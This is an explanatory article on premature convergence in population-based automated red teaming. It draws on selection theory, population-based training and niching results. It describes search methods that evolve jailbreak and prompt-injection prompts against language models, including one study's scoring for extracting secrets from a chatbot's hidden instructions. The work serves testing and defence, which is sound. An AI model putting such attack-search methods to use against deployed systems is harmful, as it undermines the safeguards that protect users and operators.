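# Premature convergence in population-based automated red teaming

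## What is population-based automated red teaming, and what is premature convergence?

Automated red teaming uses software, usually with the help of a second language model, to find inputs that make a language model misbehave. It replaces some of the slow, costly work of writing such inputs by hand. According to *TriPlay-RL* (2026), researchers first had language models write test cases directly, and later turned to optimisation and search for efficiency. Population-based methods are among these search methods. They maintain a population of attack prompts, score each one against the model under test, keep the best, refill the population with copies or variants of those, and repeat. Such searches are prone to premature convergence, a problem computer scientists have known about for decades, in which the population collapses onto near-identical candidates before the search has explored much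 of the space.

Only some automated red teaming methods use a population. *Learning to Coordinate* (2026) lists gradient optimisation, genetic search, template mutation, iterative refinement and branching search among the existing approaches. In their survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) say genetic search is appealing because it needs only a score for each candidate. It therefore works on models whose internals the tester cannot see, and on objects such as prompts, for which a gradient is hard or impossible to obtain.

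The model under test is the target. A behaviour is one kind of harmful output that a test tries to elicit, such as a single item in a benchmark. The judge is the classifier or model that scores whether an attack succeeded. Fitness is the score by which a search ranks its candidates, and it may come from a judge or from something simpler. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, send the target's reply to a moderation tool, take its score from 0 to 1 for one category of harm, and multiply it by 0.85 if the reply is a refusal. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested whether a chatbot would reveal three secrets in its hidden instructions, so they needed no judging model. Their software searched each reply and gave 0.30 for each secret it found, 0.10 for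 the bot's persona name and 0.05 for every run of seven or more words from the instructions.

In both cases, fitness is a single number that describes the target's reply and carries no information about how the attack worked. Two prompts that both score 0.7 therefore rank equally, whether they exploit quite different weaknesses or differ only by a comma.

The main result is usually the attack success rate, the share of behaviours or attempts for which an attack succeeds within a stated budget. The rate depends on the denominator. Deep and colleagues sent ten attacks in each round and report some leak rates per round and others per attack, and a per-round rate can be up to ten times as high as a per-attack rate. The budget can also change whether a defence appears to hold. After 25 rounds, only the baseline with no defence had failed completely. When they ran the campaigns for longer, five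 of the defences reached a severity score of 0.9 or more, the earliest in round 39 and the latest in round 277.

### One generation of the search

Dong and colleagues give the general form of the loop. The search selects parents from a population of *N* candidates according to fitness and varies them to produce offspring. It then chooses the next generation from the old population and the offspring together. Fitness can therefore affect the choice of parents and the choice of survivors, and designs differ in where they use it.

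A run begins with seed prompts. Shelar and Desell sampled 50 from published collections of harmful questions and started every run from the same set. Deep and colleagues drew at random in the first round from a library of more than 40 attack strategies in eight categories. The software then sends every candidate to the target, collects the reply and computes the fitness. Each score requires at least one query, so researchers often state a run's limit in evaluations; Shelar and Desell allowed 2,000 per run.

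Selection decides which candidates leave descendants. Copying carries a selected candidate's text into the next generation unchanged, while variation alters it. *An Overview of Genetic Algorithms* (Beasley, Bull and Martin, 1993) describes the classical genetic algorithm, in which candidates are typically strings of binary digits. Crossover cuts two parents at the same random point and swaps their tails. It happens with a probability between 0.6 and 1, and otherwise the offspring are duplicates of their parents. Mutation then changes each position with a small probability, typically 0.001.

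Cutting a prompt at a random point usually breaks it, so attack searches commonly use a language model to rewrite one parent or blend two. A random flip ignores what a string means, whereas a language model told to improve an attack will often return the same attack in other words. In one case from Deep and colleagues, a rewrite raised an attack's score from 0.10 to 0.95 without changing its framing. A variant is thus likely to stay in its parent's attack family, the group of attacks that use the same approach in different wording. If a family dies out, rewriting the remaining prompts may not bring it back.

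### Truncation-and-copy

Truncation selection is a simple way to choose which individuals reproduce. *Evolutionary Dataset Optimisation* (2019) defines it as taking a fixed number of the fittest individuals as the parents of the next generation. The rest leave no descendants, even if they fell just below the cutoff. If copies or slight variants of the survivors then refill the population, the combined rule is truncation-and-copy. Truncation is efficient but can lead to premature convergence, so the method in *Evolutionary Dataset Optimisation* also lets a few randomly chosen individuals become parents.

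Current red-teaming software uses versions of this rule. Deep and colleagues hold ten attack prompts in each round, carry the top five forward and have a language model rewrite them. In each round after the first, they combine these rewrites with prompts that respond to patterns in the target's earlier replies and prompts that use strategies the campaign has tried least or not at all. A tracker records which strategies have been tried, so that the search eventually covers every strategy in the library.

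Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, choose parents at random and use fitness to decide which prompts survive. Their search adds five blends and five rewrites to the existing 35 prompts, then removes the ten that rank lowest. This selection is milder than in the prompt-injection study, since it keeps 35 of 45 candidates while Deep and colleagues keep five of ten. But a strong prompt can stay in the population indefinitely, and its descendants only need to outrank the weakest prompts to stay too.

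The candidates can be programs as well as prompts. In *AgenticRed* (2026), each candidate is a whole red-teaming system. A language model programs several new systems in each generation, and only the best performers on an initial test set remain in the archive. *RedDarwin* (2026) evolves executable attack procedures and uses test results to choose which new ones enter the population. In these designs, the methods used to produce prompts can become uniform.

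The best-known use of truncation-and-copy in machine learning is outside red teaming. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) describes training a population of neural networks in parallel, with 10 to 80 networks in the experiments on game-playing agents. Each network had its own hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate. In the truncation version of the method, the software ranks the networks by performance at intervals. It replaces the weights and hyperparameters of each network in the bottom 20% with copies from a network drawn at random from the top 20%. It then multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, or draws a new value, and training resumes.

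On 15 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional game environments, the method averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for a baseline that tried random hyperparameters with the same number of networks. In a toy problem with two networks, copying accounted for most of the gain, and the random changes added little. But Jaderberg and colleagues call the method greedy. With ten or fewer networks, its results were more variable and sometimes poorer, which they attribute to the population being too small to maintain diversity. Populations of 20 to 40 networks were enough for consistent gains.

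Those numbers do not carry over directly to attack prompts, because copied networks keep training with different settings and can drift apart, while copied prompts stay identical until something rewrites them. Population-based training also returns only the best network, so variety in the population matters only as a means of finding it.

### Convergence, and what takes the place of a gene

Beasley and colleagues define convergence as a population's progression towards uniformity. A gene, their term for one of the parameters that make up a candidate, has converged when 95% of the population share the same value. The population has converged when all its genes have. They credit the 95% convention to De Jong's 1975 dissertation, *An Analysis of the Behavior of a Class of Genetic Adaptive Systems*. In populations as small as those of the attack searches above, a gene has converged only when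 all or almost all candidates share the same value, which means all ten in a population of ten and at least 34 in a population of 35.

Designers of genetic algorithms normally want the population to converge on the best available solution. Convergence is premature when the genes of a few fairly good but suboptimal candidates come to dominate, which can happen within a few generations. The population is then stuck at a local maximum, a point that is better than everything near it but not the best overall. According to Beasley and colleagues, the search stalls there because crossover between almost identical parents produces little that is new, and mutation alone amounts to a slow random search. They trace the problem to the finite size of real populations. The theory that recommends giving candidates offspring in proportion to their fitness assumes an infinite population, and in a finite one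 the same policy lets the genes of a few early high scorers spread through the population. Chance can also make a finite population uniform when every candidate is equally fit, a process known as genetic drift.

A researcher who tests a genetic algorithm on a mathematical function with a known maximum can check whether the algorithm stopped too soon. A red team can't check this way because it doesn't know the best attacks in advance. It can see that its final population is uniform, but it needs attacks from another source to show that the search missed better or different ones.

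Uniformity is harder to detect among texts, because a prompt has no list of parameters to compare. Comparing the wording can mislead. As Shelar and Desell point out, prompts with different wording may be functionally equivalent, and prompts with similar wording may ask for contradictory things. The same prompt can also draw different replies from different targets. Researchers therefore have to choose a distance and check whether two prompts lie within it.

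Shelar and Desell compared two ways to measure the distance between prompts. The first uses a small model called MiniLM to turn each prompt into an embedding, a vector of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two prompts is (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it runs from 0 for vectors that point the same way to 1 for opposite ones. The second uses a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. It scores the implication in each direction, and the distance is one minus the average of the two scores, so two prompts are close only if each implies the other.

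The two distances grouped the same archive of 3,139 prompts differently. Grouping by embeddings produced clusters that each mostly covered one topic. Grouping by implication, with a clustering method that links chains of near neighbours, produced a few dominant clusters of mixed topics. A claim that a population has converged is therefore incomplete unless the measure is specified. Both measures compare only the text of the prompts, and Shelar and Desell caution that a large distance on the implication measure does not show that two prompts produce different behaviour in the target.

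For a red team, the closest counterpart of a gene is the attack family. By De Jong's rule, a population of ten prompts that all impersonate an authority has converged on one attack family, even if the prompts cover ten topics, share no sentences, and might well be far apart in an embedding space. Attack family is the only one of these properties that bears on which of the target's weaknesses the search is probing.

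### Finding one attack and mapping many

How much premature convergence matters depends on the purpose of the search. If a team needs only one attack that works, convergence is harmless, provided the population converges on something that succeeds. Deep and colleagues were largely in that position, since one reply containing the secrets was enough to show that a defence had failed. Ten variants of one successful prompt would have served them as well as ten unrelated ones.

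That condition can fail. In every campaign that broke a defence, Deep and colleagues saw a long stretch of scores near zero and then a jump to 0.9 or more in a single round. In one example, two lines of attack scored zero, and the breakthrough came from an unrelated strategy. A search that only refined its current highest-scoring attacks might have had very little to refine. So even a team that wants a single attack can benefit from variety early on, before it knows which approach will work.

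Other teams want to catalogue the ways a model fails, usually so that developers can fix them. To do this, *T-MAP* (2026), a method for testing agents that use software tools, keeps a grid of risk categories and attack styles. Each cell stores the best attack found so far for one combination, and the whole grid is called a quality-diversity archive. The search in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) selects prompts without such a grid. It keeps prompts that add something new as well as those that improve the attack, and discards redundant ones. According to Dong and colleagues, evaluations of quality-diversity red teaming report behavioural coverage alongside attack success. An archive's coverage is the share of its cells that the search has filled. Because the designers chose the cells, a full archive can still miss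 weaknesses that the grid does not describe.

When the goal is to map a model's vulnerabilities, convergence is a failure even if every prompt in the final population succeeds, and attack success rate does not measure it. Suppose one search elicits 90 of 100 behaviours with a single attack family, and another elicits the same 90 with six families, including that one. Both have an attack success rate of 90%, but a developer who trains the model to resist everything the first search found has addressed only one family and learned nothing about the other five.

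## Why does copying the best attacks drive out the others?

Consider a population of *N* attack prompts from which a search keeps the best fraction *T* in each generation. To return to *N* prompts, it must turn each survivor into 1/*T* copies. Suppose for now that the copies are exact, that a prompt gets the same score every time, and that one prompt belongs to an attack family that outscores all the others. That prompt survives and becomes 1/*T* prompts. Those survive too and multiply by 1/*T* again, so the family has (1/*T*)^*t* members after *t* generations. It fills the population after

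*t* = ln *N* / ln(1/*T*)

generations, rounded up to a whole number.

With *N* = 100 and *T* = 0.2, the search keeps 20 prompts and makes five copies of each. The best family grows from 1 member to 5 and then to 25. Only 20 prompts survive, so they all come from this family, and their copies fill the next generation. The formula gives 2.86, which rounds up to three generations. By then the search has scored 300 prompts, while Shelar and Desell allowed 2,000 evaluations per run.

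### Takeover time

This number of generations is called the takeover time. *On the Impact of Mutation-Selection Balance on the Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms* (Lehre and Yao, 2018) describes it as a measure of selection pressure that excludes mutation and crossover. A short takeover time means strong pressure. The lecture slides *Evolutionary Computing* give the same formula in different symbols.

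Truncation depends only on rank, so the size of the best family's advantage does not appear in the formula. A family that always scores 0.82 displaces families that always score 0.80 as quickly as it would displace families that always score 0.10. Other selection rules are slower. In *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, Goldberg and Deb analysed proportionate selection, which gives candidates offspring in proportion to their fitness. Under this rule, a family's share of the population is multiplied each generation by the ratio of its fitness to the average. One prompt that scores 0.82 among 99 that score 0.80 would need about 370 generations to grow to 99 copies. Goldberg and Deb also analysed linear ranking, in which the number of offspring falls steadily from the best candidate to the worst. Its strongest form would need about nine generations for the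 same growth.

Some searches make new prompts compete with old ones, as Zhang and colleagues do when they add ten prompts to 35 and remove the lowest-scoring ten. If each new prompt were a copy of one randomly chosen parent, the best family would grow by about 29% per generation and take over in about 14 generations. *A Tight Runtime Analysis for the (μ + λ) EA* (2018) gives Sudholt's bound for such designs, which is that with μ parents and λ offspring, the average takeover time is at most of the order of (μ log μ)/λ + log μ generations. Producing fewer offspring at a time therefore spreads takeover over more generations, but delays it only a little when measured in queries. Fourteen generations of ten new prompts use 140 queries, while truncating the same population of 35 to its top fifth would lead to takeover in three generations and 105 queries.

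Goldberg and Deb found that the best candidates multiply unusually fast in Genitor, an algorithm that repeatedly replaces the worst member of the population. They argue that this fast growth causes premature convergence, and that this is one reason Genitor needs remedies such as large populations or several separate ones.

### Selection intensity and loss of diversity

Takeover time describes the best family's spread over a whole run, while selection intensity describes a single round. Selection intensity is the difference between the average fitness of the survivors and that of the whole population, usually expressed in standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the selection intensity of truncation equals the height of the standard normal curve at the cutoff, divided by the surviving fraction *T*. That gives 0.280/0.2 = 1.40 when a fifth survive and 0.399/0.5 = 0.80 when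 half do. In a population with a mean score of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the survivors would average 0.44 in the first case and 0.38 in the second. These figures are only a rough guide for red teaming because attack scores can be far from normal, as they were in the campaigns of Deep and colleagues.

Stricter selection has diminishing returns. The conversion table in Groen Kennisnet's *9.5.1 Appendix* lists a selection intensity of 2.665 when the top 1% are selected. Selecting the top 1% instead of the top 20% therefore less than doubles the gain in average fitness from one round, but it raises the best family's growth factor from 5 to 100, and that family takes over in one generation.

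Loss of diversity is the proportion of candidates that selection leaves without offspring. Motoki's *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes* takes this definition from Blickle and Thiele, who estimate the loss as 1 − *T* for truncation that keeps a fraction *T* of the candidates. Their estimate is exact if every survivor gets the same number of copies. If the software draws parents at random from the survivors, some are never drawn, and Motoki shows that the loss in a large population is (1 − *T*) + *T*e^(−1/*T*). This makes almost no difference at *T* = 0.2, where the loss is still about 80%, but at *T* = 0.5 it raises the loss from 50% to 57%.

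Despite its name, loss of diversity does not measure how different the discarded candidates were. Discarding 80 rewordings of one attack gives the same figure as discarding the only members of 80 attack families. Motoki considers this useful for comparing selection rules, since the figure does not depend on what the population contained. A red team that wants to know what it has lost also needs to count families.

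### Drift among equally good families

A family can also disappear by chance, even when no other family is better. If all 100 prompts are equally fit, the 20 survivors are a random sample. If the population starts with ten families of ten prompts each, each family has about a 10% chance of having no survivors, so on average about one of the ten disappears in the first generation.

The rate of this genetic drift follows from the copying rule. Each prompt in the new generation has four siblings among the other 99, so two prompts picked at random share a parent, and therefore a family, with probability 4/99. Otherwise their parents are two random members of the previous generation, and the prompts are as likely to belong to different families as two random prompts from that generation. The chance that two prompts belong to different families is therefore multiplied by 95/99 each generation,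 a drop of about 4%, and halves in about 17 generations.

For other settings, the chance of sharing a parent is (1/*T* − 1)/(*N* − 1). Small populations drift quickly. With ten prompts and five survivors, the chance is one in nine, and variety halves in about six generations. The table compares three levels of truncation in a population of 100 where every survivor gets the same number of copies. Its last column assumes that all families are equally fit.

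| Fraction kept (*T*) | Growth of the best family per generation | Takeover time (generations) | Selection intensity | Loss of diversity | Generations for variety to halve by drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ×2 | 7 | 0.80 | 50% | 68 |
| 0.2 | ×5 | 3 | 1.40 | 80% | 17 |
| 0.1 | ×10 | 2 | 1.76 | 90% | 7 |

The last column can decline slowly even when most families disappear in a single round. If the 100 prompts start in 100 different families, at most 20 families can survive the first round at *T* = 0.2. Yet the chance that two prompts belong to different families falls only from 100% to 96%, because the 20 remaining families are equally large.

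Ties are likely in red teaming when the judge only records success or failure. Once more than 20 of the 100 prompts succeed, the score doesn't determine which 20 to keep, so another rule must break the tie, such as a random draw or the order of the prompts in a file. Drawing parents at random causes drift even without selection. According to Motoki, it leaves about 37% of a large population without offspring in each round.

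### Variation against selection

Attack searches rewrite their survivors, and some of the rewrites belong to a different family. Suppose a fraction *m* of the best family's copies leave it this way. While the family is small, it grows by a factor of (1 − *m*)/*T* per generation instead of 1/*T*. With *T* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.1, the factor is 4.5. At this *T*, the family would stop growing only if at least 80% of its copies left it.

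Lehre and Yao analyse this balance in a simpler setting, where candidates are strings of binary digits and fitness is mostly the number of 1s at the start of the string. Selection makes long runs of 1s more common, while mutation breaks them, and longer runs are easier to break. The population settles where the two effects cancel out. Lehre and Yao then place the best solutions near a balance point a fraction σ of the way along the string. If a string has χ mutations on average and the best candidate produces η offspring on average, the search finds a solution in a reasonable time when η = e^(χσ). If selection is slightly weaker, or stronger by more than a certain margin, the time grows exponentially with the length of the string. Because the right balance depends on σ, no single ratio of selection to mutation suits every problem.

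Variation can also make a population look more diverse than its ancestry is. Suppose one family supplies all 20 survivors, and 10% of the copies land in other families. The next generation has 90 members of the dominant family and ten newcomers. If the newcomers come from ten different families, there are 11 families in total, and two randomly chosen prompts differ in family 19% of the time. By De Jong's 95% convention, this population has not converged. But if no newcomer scores high enough to survive, the dominant family supplies all the parents again, and another ten newcomers replace the last ten. This can continue for the rest of the run, with 11 families in every generation but only one reproducing. Counting the families among the parents would reveal this.

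Newcomers may fail because they are first drafts competing against members of the dominant family that have been through several rounds of rewriting. In the case from Deep and colleagues where rewriting raised an attack from 0.10 to 0.95, the first version would have had little chance against a population of refined prompts that scored 0.5, and a strict cutoff would have removed it before it could be rewritten.

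### Noisy judges

The explanation so far has assumed that each prompt has a fixed score. In practice, a target that samples its replies can refuse a prompt once and comply the next time, and a judge can score similar replies differently. Selection therefore favours prompts that scored well by chance as well as prompts that are good.

Suppose 100 prompts from 100 different families each succeed one time in ten, and the search tests each of them once. About ten will succeed. The search keeps 20 prompts, made up of those ten and ten of the failures. The ten that succeeded supply half of the next generation, and 80 families that were just as good are gone. This is the same drift as before, but it looks like a successful search in the records because the survivors have a much higher recorded success rate than the prompts they replaced.

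When prompts do differ in quality, noise makes progress look larger than it is. Suppose true quality again has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the scores include normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation. The fifth of prompts with the highest recorded scores will average about 0.50 on those scores, but their true average will be about 0.40. Half of the apparent improvement is luck and will disappear when the search scores their copies.

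Noise also makes it harder for a search to find what is really best. *Let's Get Ready to Rumble* (Sastry and Goldberg, 2004) models genetic algorithms on problems made up of separate parts. Random noise multiplies both the population size they need and their convergence time by √(1 + σ_N²/σ_f²), where σ_N² is the variance of the noise and σ_f² is the variance of fitness. With equal variances, each rises by 41% and the number of evaluations doubles. Slower convergence does not protect variety in truncation-and-copy, because the search still discards 80% of its candidates in every round, and drift continues at the usual rate even if the scores are pure noise.

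Copying corrects some of these errors. If a weak prompt scores well by luck and the search copies it five times, the copies get five new scores and soon lose their share of the population. But if a good prompt fails its single trial and is discarded, the search never tests it again. Scoring each prompt several times before selection would help. Averaging four independent scores cuts the variance of the noise to a quarter, but takes four times as many queries.

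Repeated scoring does not correct a judge's consistent errors. If a judge always mistakes one kind of harmless reply for a harmful one, the prompts that elicit it have a lasting fitness advantage. At *T* = 0.2, they can fill a population of 100 in three generations, so that the search converges on the judge's error.

### Greedy selection in population-based training

Much of the experimental evidence on greedy copying comes from population-based training of neural networks. Jaderberg and colleagues reported poorer results for populations of ten or fewer, which is consistent with drift being stronger in small populations. But they also found that truncation did slightly better than a gentler rule when they trained image-generating networks. Under the gentler rule, each network was compared with one other, chosen at random, and copied it if the other scored higher.

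The harm from greedy selection may appear only late in training. Dalibard and Jaderberg made this point in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021), noting that good hand-tuned schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training before lowering it. Lowering it early tends to improve performance quickly, so networks that lower it early score higher in the next comparison and replace networks that might have done better in the end.

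Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, trace the problem to how often selection takes place. They trained 32 agents on each of five simulated movement tasks. After every million training steps, the bottom quarter copied agents from the top quarter. They compared this with a random search, in which 32 agents started with random settings and never copied each other. After 50 million steps, population-based training was ahead on three tasks and behind on two, one of them by less than 1%. After a billion steps, it was behind on four of the five. Between those two points, population-based training's score on the two-legged Walker2D task rose only from 3,822 to 3,870, while random search's rose from 3,309 to 7,005.

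Doulazmi and colleagues identify two ways that selecting too often does harm. The settings can collapse, as when learning rates fall too early, and repeated cloning can make the agents too similar. To rule out collapsing settings and test cloning alone, they gave all the agents the same fixed settings and let them copy only weights. Cloning improved results on two tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, but on others it could leave the population behind agents that never copied.

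Their remedy splits the 32 agents into four groups of eight. One group selects every 1 million steps, and the others every 10, 25 and 50 million. Better agents from other groups can replace weak ones, but a slow group that imports an agent from a faster one copies only the agent's weights and keeps its own settings. This design had the highest average score on all five tasks at both points, reaching 9,545 on Walker2D after a billion steps. Ordinary population-based training also improved when selection was less frequent, and most of the slower versions beat random search, but the best interval differed between tasks. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) avoids choosing an interval in advance by starting with a short one and doubling it at each restart.

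These results apply only partly to attack prompts. Prompts do not improve between rounds of selection as networks do, so the closest equivalent of a longer interval would be to rewrite a new prompt several times before it has to compete. An agent that finds a good strategy by luck stores it in its weights, and Jaderberg and colleagues count the rapid spread of such discoveries as a benefit. Copying a prompt that got a high score by luck from a noisy judge does not spread any such discovery.

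Copying does not always eliminate every alternative. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), the population kept exploring both of the available loss functions, the formulas that training tries to minimise, throughout a run. Mutation repeatedly moved the lineage that produced the best model between training regimes. Such moves are probably easier for a network than for a prompt, because a network keeps its weights when its settings change, while a new approach to a prompt often means starting again from a weak first draft.

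### When stronger selection preserves more ancestry

Weaker selection does not always preserve more variety. Schertzer and Wences (2023) prove this for one model in *Relative vs absolute fitness in a population genetics model*. Each of *N* individuals has many offspring, and fitter parents have more offspring at any given level of fitness. The *N*^γ fittest offspring survive a first cull, where γ is greater than 1. A weighted lottery then picks *N* of them, with weights proportional to e^(βy) for an offspring of fitness *y*. At β = 0 the lottery ignores fitness, and as β grows it approaches pure truncation. Schertzer and Wences suggest that a low β could represent an experimenter who cannot assess fitness clearly, so the lottery is a possible model of a noisy judge.

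One measure of diversity is how many generations back two random individuals have their most recent common ancestor. When β is below 1 − 1/γ, the average is 1/β generations, whatever the population size *N*. Above that threshold, the average grows in proportion to log *N*. With γ = 2 and *N* = 1,000, the large-population formulas give 2.5 generations at β = 0.4 and about 6 at β = 0.9, so the common ancestor is further back under the stronger selection.

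Whether a few attacks dominate depends on the fitness gaps between survivors. Weak selection draws survivors mostly from the large middle of the pool, where fitness varies widely. The few fittest survivors are then far ahead of the rest and produce most of the next generation. Strong selection draws from the top of the pool, where survivors are close in fitness, so no small group dominates.

Truncation-and-copy lacks the feature that drives this result, because it gives every survivor the same number of copies, however high it scores. The model also requires a large surplus of offspring. With *N* = 100 and γ = 2, the lottery would draw from 10,000 candidates in each generation, five times as many as Shelar and Desell evaluated in a whole run. The result is a reason to doubt that adding randomness to selection always preserves variety, especially when top scorers can have many more offspring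 than the rest. It gives little reason to expect that strict truncation will keep many attack families alive. Even under strong selection in the model, two random individuals out of 1,000 typically share an ancestor within about ten generations, and in a large population that ancestor was almost certainly the fittest of its generation.

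## When can a search keep more than one kind of solution?

Computer scientists have designed many selection rules to protect variety and have proved when some of them work. Most of these proofs concern TwoMax, a deliberately simple test function. Each candidate is a string of *n* binary digits, and its fitness is the number of 1s or the number of 0s, whichever is larger. With *n* = 100, a string with 70 ones and a string with 30 ones both score 70. The function has two peaks of equal height, the string of all 1s and the string of all 0s, and the search succeeds when it has found both.

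TwoMax is the simplest model of a target with two unrelated weaknesses. Random strings start near the valley between the peaks, with about as many 1s as 0s, and can climb either slope one digit at a time, so finding one peak is easy. For strings of *n* digits, a search that holds a single string and accepts any change that does not lower its score needs on the order of *n* log *n* evaluations. Keeping strings on both slopes is harder. In *Theoretical analysis of diversity mechanisms for global exploration*, Friedrich, Oliveto and colleagues compared a plain algorithm with several rules for protecting diversity on a simple two-peaked function, and showed that the search needs such a rule but that not every rule succeeds. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) surveys these theorems and later ones.

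### Three searches that lose a peak

The plain algorithm holds μ random strings. At each step it picks a parent at random and makes a copy in which each digit flips with probability 1/*n*. The child replaces one of the lowest-scoring strings if it scores at least as well. Selection is much weaker than under truncation, because every string has the same chance of becoming a parent and at most one leaves the population per step.

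The algorithm still loses a peak when its population is small. If the population size μ grows more slowly than *n*/log *n*, the probability that the algorithm finds both peaks within *n*^(*n*−1) steps tends to zero as *n* grows. For *n* = 100, that is 10^198 steps. The proof starts when the search finds its first peak, say the string of all 0s. About 37% of that string's children are exact copies, because no digit flips. Each step produces the other peak with probability at most 1/*n*, because at least one particular digit has to flip. In a small population, the copies usually replace everything else before the search finds the other peak. The search can then reach that peak only by flipping all *n* digits at once, which has probability *n*^(−*n*).

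Rejecting any child identical to a string already in the population also fails if μ grows more slowly than the square root of *n*. The string of all 0s has *n* neighbours that differ from it in one digit, and each scores *n* − 1, at least as much as any string still climbing the other slope. These near-copies fill the population instead of exact copies. A red team that only filters out repeated prompts faces the same problem, since a language model can reword a successful attack in almost unlimited ways.

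A stricter rule allows only one string per score, so a new child replaces any existing string with the same fitness. Sudholt reports that this also fails, even for much larger populations, and that the average time to find both peaks is exponential in *n*. Once strings on one slope reach its peak, they spread back down easily, because most single flips near a peak lead downhill. Strings on the other slope still need the much rarer uphill flips. When the two groups meet at the same score, the newer string replaces the older one, so the group that produces children more easily makes most of these replacements. On attack prompts, this rule would treat unrelated attacks with equal scores as duplicates.

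### Competing only with relatives

Most of the rules that do better on TwoMax are forms of niching, which makes similar candidates compete mainly with each other so that several groups can survive. In deterministic crowding, a child competes only with its own parent and replaces the parent if it scores at least as well. Without crossover, a population of μ candidates becomes μ separate lines of descent that never displace each other.

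By symmetry, each line ends at either peak with probability one half. The other μ − 1 lines all reach the same peak as the first with probability 2^(1−μ). Deterministic crowding therefore finds both peaks with probability at least 1 − 2^(1−μ), in average time of order μ*n* log *n*. With ten strings, the probability is at least 0.998. The drawback is that the search has to improve μ strings instead of one.

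Covantes Osuna and Sudholt (2018), in *Runtime Analysis of Probabilistic Crowding and Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation*, argue that this is the best possible success rate for any rule that never accepts a worse string. If all the starting strings happen to lie on one slope, such a search has practically no way to cross the valley.

Covantes Osuna and Sudholt also analysed probabilistic crowding, in which a child competes with its parent but the winner is chosen at random, weighted by fitness. A child with fitness *f*(*y*) replaces a parent with fitness *f*(*x*) with probability *f*(*y*)/(*f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*)). This mild selection was meant to protect weaker groups, but on TwoMax it is so mild that the search hardly climbs. If a parent has 60 ones out of 100, mutation turns an average of 0.6 ones into zeros and 0.4 zeros into ones, so the average child is slightly worse.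 A child that scores 59 still beats its parent 49.6% of the time. Because selection is almost random, mutation pulls every line back towards the valley between the two peaks. They proved that even exponentially many steps almost never produce a string much better than a random one. In their experiments with *n* = 100 and populations of 2 to 1,024, no run found either peak.

Probabilistic crowding can work if the fitness scale exaggerates small differences. In *Runtime Analysis of Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (Covantes Osuna and Sudholt, 2022), the fitness is α raised to the power of the original score. The search succeeds once α is somewhat larger than *e* times *n*, or about 272 for *n* = 100. A child that is one point worse then survives fewer than one in 270 contests, so the rule behaves almost exactly like deterministic crowding. Unscaled probabilistic crowding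 therefore fails partly because of how the scores are scaled. If a judge gives a parent 0.1 and its child 0.9, the unscaled rule already picks the child 90% of the time.

Restricted tournament selection draws *w* members of the population at random and has the child compete with the one most similar to it, which need not be its parent. If *w* is large, the draw almost always includes the parent or something close to it, and the method behaves like deterministic crowding. If *w* is small, all the strings in the draw may come from the other slope, so a child of the larger group can eliminate a member of the smaller one.

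The proof of success requires *w* to be at least 2.5μ ln *n*, which is 369 for 32 strings of 100 digits. A window of eight was enough at that size in the 2018 experiments. Eight random draws from 32 strings miss the parent 78% of the time, but they rarely miss every string on the parent's slope while both groups are large. Drawing without replacement, so that no string appears twice, lowers the proven requirement to *w* = μ. It can also slow the search, because one slope may shrink to a single string, which then takes a long time to reach its peak.

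### Penalising crowds

Fitness sharing lets any two strings compete but lowers the score of strings in crowded regions. It divides each string's fitness by the sum of its similarities to every member of the population, including itself. Similarity is 1 for strings at distance 0 and falls steadily to 0 at a chosen radius σ. In the TwoMax proofs, distance is the difference in the number of 1s, and σ is *n*/2.

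Suppose a population with *n* = 100 contains two copies of the all-1s string and one string with 40 ones and 60 zeros. The two copies score 100 each, but sharing reduces each score to 50. The third string scores 60 and has no neighbours within the radius, so its score stays at 60. One of the all-1s copies is therefore removed next, because those copies now have the lowest score.

Sharing can also lead a search to both peaks when every string starts on the same slope. Once enough strings are near a peak, the benefit of moving the lowest string away from the others outweighs its loss in raw fitness, so the search moves it down the slope, across the valley and up the other side. With three or more strings and one child per step, the search always finds both peaks, again in an average time of the order of μ*n* log *n*. With only two strings, more than half of runs end with both on the same peak.

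Sharing can fail to keep different kinds of solution when a search produces several children at a time. If one group produces many children at once, sharing lowers the score of the whole group, and the search may discard all of it. Sudholt reports that a search with two parents and two children per step almost always puts both strings on the same peak at some point. This matters for attack searches, which usually work in batches. One fix is to score whole populations instead of individuals and keep the best combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Zhang and colleagues choose 35 survivors from 45 prompts, which can be done in about 3.2 billion ways.

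Clearing is a harsher version of the same idea. The best string within a radius σ keeps its fitness, and all the others within that radius drop to zero. A niche can also have several winners, up to a capacity κ. Since the losers all have zero fitness, selection no longer moves them toward the peak. They drift at random while the winner stays there, and one may eventually cross the valley to another peak.

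Covantes Osuna and Sudholt (2018), in *On the Runtime Analysis of the Clearing Diversity-Preserving Mechanism*, proved that clearing finds both peaks when σ = *n*/2 and the population has at least κ*n*²/4 strings. For *n* = 100 and one winner per niche, this is 2,500 strings. They suspect that a population size proportional to *n* would be enough, but they also proved that populations much smaller than *n* can fail. The winner keeps producing children close to itself, and in a small population their descendants replace the strings that are moving away from the winner before any of those strings gets far enough.

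The same work shows that the result can depend heavily on the distance measure. If the radius is 1 and distance is the difference in the number of 1s, strings with the same number of 1s share a niche. A population large enough to hold all 101 niches then finds both peaks of a 100-digit TwoMax. If distance is instead the number of positions in which two strings differ, every distinct string has its own niche, so clearing only prevents duplicates, and small populations lose a peak as before.

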